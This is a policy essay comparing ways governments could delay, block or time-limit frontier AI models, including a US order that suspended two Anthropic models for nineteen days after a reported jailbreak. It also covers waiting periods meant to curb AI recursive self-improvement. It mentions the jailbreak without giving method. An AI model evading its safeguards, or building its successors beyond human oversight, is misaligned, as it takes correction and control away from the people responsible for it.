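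An authority's power over a frontier AI model can take several forms. Suppose a company finishes a model on March 1.

- With a power to delay, the authority can hold the model back for a limited time. If the limit is 60 days, the company can release the model on April 30, whatever officials have found by then.
- With a power to block, the authority can keep the model off the market indefinitely, but it usually has to decide to do so. If officials do nothing, the company can release the model on March 1.
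- With a permission that expires, the company can use the model until a set date, such as the following March 1. It must then stop unless the authority renews the permission.

### Where current rules and proposals stand

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for advanced AI, DW reports. Companies can submit a model for government review before release, but they can also release it without review. Two proposals that went further followed within days. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require testing before release. Anthropic (2026) then published a framework under which the government could block dangerous models. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added limits on using one model to build the next.

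The Senate's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar a release if the company refused the Energy Department's demands for information, even if the department considered the model safe. Under the EU's AI Act, providers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, but the Commission can now test these models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

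| Rule or proposal | What the authority can do | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Review models that companies volunteer | The company can release the model |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Demand information, and bar release if the company refuses | The company can release the model |
| EU AI Act | Test a model, and restrict or withdraw it | The model stays on the market |
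| OpenAI's blueprint | Delay release until a deadline | The company can release the model after the deadline |
| Anthropic's framework | Block models after certain violations | The company can release the model |
| Amodei's plan | Block training or release, and lengthen a waiting period | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days |

In all six cases, silence eventually lets the work proceed. None of them uses a permission that expires.

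### What happens when the evaluator misses its deadline

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

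*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's blueprint line by line and borrows the blueprint's title. Khan's main criticism is that the rule would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. A company would still have to disclose the findings and could face lawsuits over severe harm, but neither would undo a catastrophe.

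Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If five companies submit models in the same week, CAISI will finish two by day 30, two more by day 60 and the last by day 90. Three of the five companies can therefore release their models before CAISI has finished testing them. Companies could submit at the same time without conspiring, since they often try to match each other's releases.

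The deadline does protect companies from an agency that takes months to reach an ordinary decision. Khan accepts the value of not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, but suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late. In the example, 30 extra days would let CAISI finish four of the five evaluations, and no company would wait more than 75 days.

More staff would also help. According to Khan, a House discussion draft implies roughly $100 million a year in funding for CAISI. If CAISI spent all of it on overseeing the five or so frontier developers, it would have about $20 million for each. Khan thinks this might still be tight, because CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for experts and build classified computing facilities. OpenAI's plan would postpone the mandatory evaluations until CAISI was ready, so the shortage of staff could delay the rule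 as well as weaken it.

### Anthropic's power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the June essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which have to pass safety tests. He wanted a regime for AI modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release.

Anthropic's framework offers several ways to do this. In one, an agency could act if a company had not published the required risk reports and evaluations, or if its outside evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or did not get enough time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or block further model releases until the company fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use.

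The framework also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose each penalty. In an emergency it could block a model immediately, but the block would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Legislators could also allow the agency to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

That last safeguard would stop officials from banning a model on a hunch, but it would also stop them from acting if the outside evaluator missed something. Companies might therefore look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests rating evaluators and assigning them at random in important cases.

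Anthropic's framework is less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the aviation agency has certified its design, so it stays grounded if the agency does nothing. Anthropic's framework would give the government more power than OpenAI's blueprint would, but a company could still release a model unless the government intervened.

### The nineteen-day shutdown

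The US government restricted access to Anthropic's best models two days after the company published its framework, and without the safeguards the framework describes. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order received on June 12 required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic or live in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic turned off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, but kept its older models available.

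The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the problem, but it did build a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

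In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable on July 1, nineteen days after the order. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change.

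Once the order was in force, the models stayed off unless the government acted, so Anthropic had to persuade it to act. This gave officials a great deal of leverage. Within three weeks, the company had promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, which the executive order had only invited companies to do.

The same leverage could serve a political purpose. Bove notes that the Defense Department had earlier labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Because the order lacked detailed reasons, it is hard to dispel the suspicion that it was retaliation, though none of this proves it was. Under the emergency power in Anthropic's framework, a 14-day block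 would have expired on June 26 unless a court upheld it.

### Would a longer stop hold?

The shutdown settled one doubt about credibility by showing that the government can take a leading model off the market within a day, but it is much less clear that the government could keep one off for a year.

Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, by Anthropic's count, but most could switch to the company's older models or to a competitor's. Even so, the government restored Mythos to selected companies and its own agencies before the dispute ended, perhaps because they had come to rely on it. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a quick settlement more valuable to the company. If the government had shut down every frontier model at once, customers would have had no comparable alternative and would have pressed much harder for an exception.

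A stop is also less effective when competitors offer models with the same ability. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, removing Fable did little to protect anyone from them and mostly sent customers elsewhere. A government that blocks one model for a dangerous ability therefore needs to test competing models for it too, which takes more staff than sending one letter. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold all equally capable models to the same standard.

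The order also covered only access to two finished models. It did not bar Anthropic from training another, so a longer shutdown would have cost the company revenue without necessarily delaying its next model.

### A wait between one model and the next

By the summer of 2026, many people inside AI companies worried about how quickly each model was helping to build the next. In July, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

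The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. By early December there were still no new laws, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

The November essay proposed that the law impose a waiting period after a company develops a model with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use the new model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

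The waiting period is meant to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei does not want to ban all use of AI in research. A waiting period separates ordinary assistance from full automation without requiring anyone to define the exact boundary.

A check at release would not serve this purpose, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. By the time a regulator examined the first model, the second might be half finished and contain faults from the first. A wait between generations gives researchers time to find such faults before they spread. It also removes some of the incentive to keep powerful models internal, since the company's own researchers have to wait whether or not it releases the model.

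Customers could get a model before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it for this work. If a 60-day wait had begun when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, it would have ended 18 days after the company announced the model. The rule would therefore have to apply to customers too, or a rival could buy access and use the model in its own research.

A waiting period requires fewer expert judgments than a safety test. The period runs whether or not anyone has decided the model is dangerous, and an understaffed agency does not have to finish an evaluation to keep it in force. But someone has to decide which models are significantly more capable, and a company might divide one large advance into several small ones. Outsiders also cannot easily see which model a company's researchers are using. Amodei's plan would give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so they could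 check.

### How much time a wait would gain

Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

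Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. The company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait after each improvement | About 2 months |
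| 14 days' wait after each improvement | About 2 weeks |
| Six weeks' delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland's model |

Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The six-week delay slows progress so little because research continued in the meantime and will improve the postponed model and its successors. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly slows the field.

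A company that waits 90 days after every model may fall behind unless its competitors wait too. This is a good argument for imposing the wait by law, which would keep the companies' positions roughly the same. The law would not bind Chinese developers, however. Amodei wants to hold them back with export controls on chips while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

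Other critics think a short wait would not address the problem. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Claude needs six more generations after rapid self-improvement begins. A 14-day wait for each would total only 12 weeks. Häggström wants companies to stop, and Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

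VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. A company that could not do so would have to stay below the threshold. This default is stricter than a waiting period, which ends on a set date even if researchers have learned nothing, unless the agency extends it.

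### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued that risk assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large companies can absorb, and that they would not work for the many small, specialized models businesses are now building. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* had reported Sacks's view that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

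A fixed compliance cost does burden smaller companies more. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and half the revenue of one earning $10 million. But Anthropic's June framework would not cover the smaller company. It applies only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and that also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A specialized model for one business would rarely approach these thresholds.

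Exempting small companies creates a different problem, because small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry particularly about models that people can download and modify, because few safeguards may survive the changes. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. Such a threshold could cover some of the smaller developers Sacks wants to protect.

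Khan identifies a more lasting route to capture. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its tests with the companies and rely partly on the companies' own measurements. A company that helps write the test for dangerous self-improvement also helps decide what counts as dangerous, and it would keep that influence even if Congress wrote a neutral law. Khan would let companies contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to check them, and keep the final say.

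The companies may not want these rules solely to exclude competitors, since Amodei's plan would also slow Anthropic's own research and let officials block its models. Yet a company can sincerely want regulation and still gain from the details. Other AI leaders backed the September call for a slowdown, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

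### What should expire

An expiry date in an AI law could end the developer's permission to work, the regulator's mandate or the rule itself. Legislators who want an expiry date have to choose among these, and each choice benefits a different group if nobody acts to renew what expires.

If a developer's permission expires, the developer has to present evidence to renew it, and the regulator can attach new conditions each time. This is the strongest default for safety. But the regulator would find it hard to refuse renewal if the permission covered models already in use, because every customer would lose them at once. After a few automatic renewals, nobody would take the threat of expiry seriously. A hostile administration could also use each renewal to extract favors, and investors would hesitate to pay for a large cluster if the developer might lose the right to use it a year later.

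A narrower permission avoids much of this. It could cover only the next step, such as training a larger model or using the newest one for AI research. If it expired, customers would keep the model they had, and the company would lose only the right to take that step. A regulator could refuse such a permission far more credibly than it could shut down a service used by millions. The company would still pay for an idle cluster, so the law should give the regulator a deadline with one short extension. It should also allow an appeal to a court.

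A regulator's mandate is less suited to an expiry date. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, and one practical reason to do so is that experts are less likely to leave well-paid jobs for an office that might close. An expiry date would force Congress to consider whether CAISI was doing any good, but the record of sunset clauses suggests that such reviews are often cursory. If Congress did not act before the date, federal testing would end, which would favor the companies.

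The danger grows if federal law has displaced the states' laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if the override takes effect before CAISI has working tests, the state rules will be gone with nothing effective in their place. The same gap would open if CAISI's mandate expired while the override stayed in force. Congress could avoid this by making the override end whenever federal testing ends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's preference for a federal law that mostly sets a minimum and lets states go further. Under such a law, the problem would be much smaller.

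The case for letting the rule itself expire is that AI rules go out of date quickly. Amodei argued in June that a strict law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. But if a rule expired after three years, AI companies would have a strong incentive to wait for it to lapse, and Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law, might fail to renew it.

Most existing clauses therefore require a review instead. Anthropic's framework would have an agency reconsider at least once a year which developers the law covers. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the European Commission must evaluate the AI Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If officials skip one of these reviews, the old rule stays in force.

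The AI Act comes closest to an expiry date in the Commission's power to update certain technical rules, including the computing threshold for the riskiest models. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Like a sunset clause, this clause sets a fixed term, but the power continues if nobody acts. That suits a technical threshold that will always need updating. A waiting period could combine the two approaches. The duty to wait would be permanent, but the wait would return to a long period set by law unless the agency published evidence each year for a shorter one.
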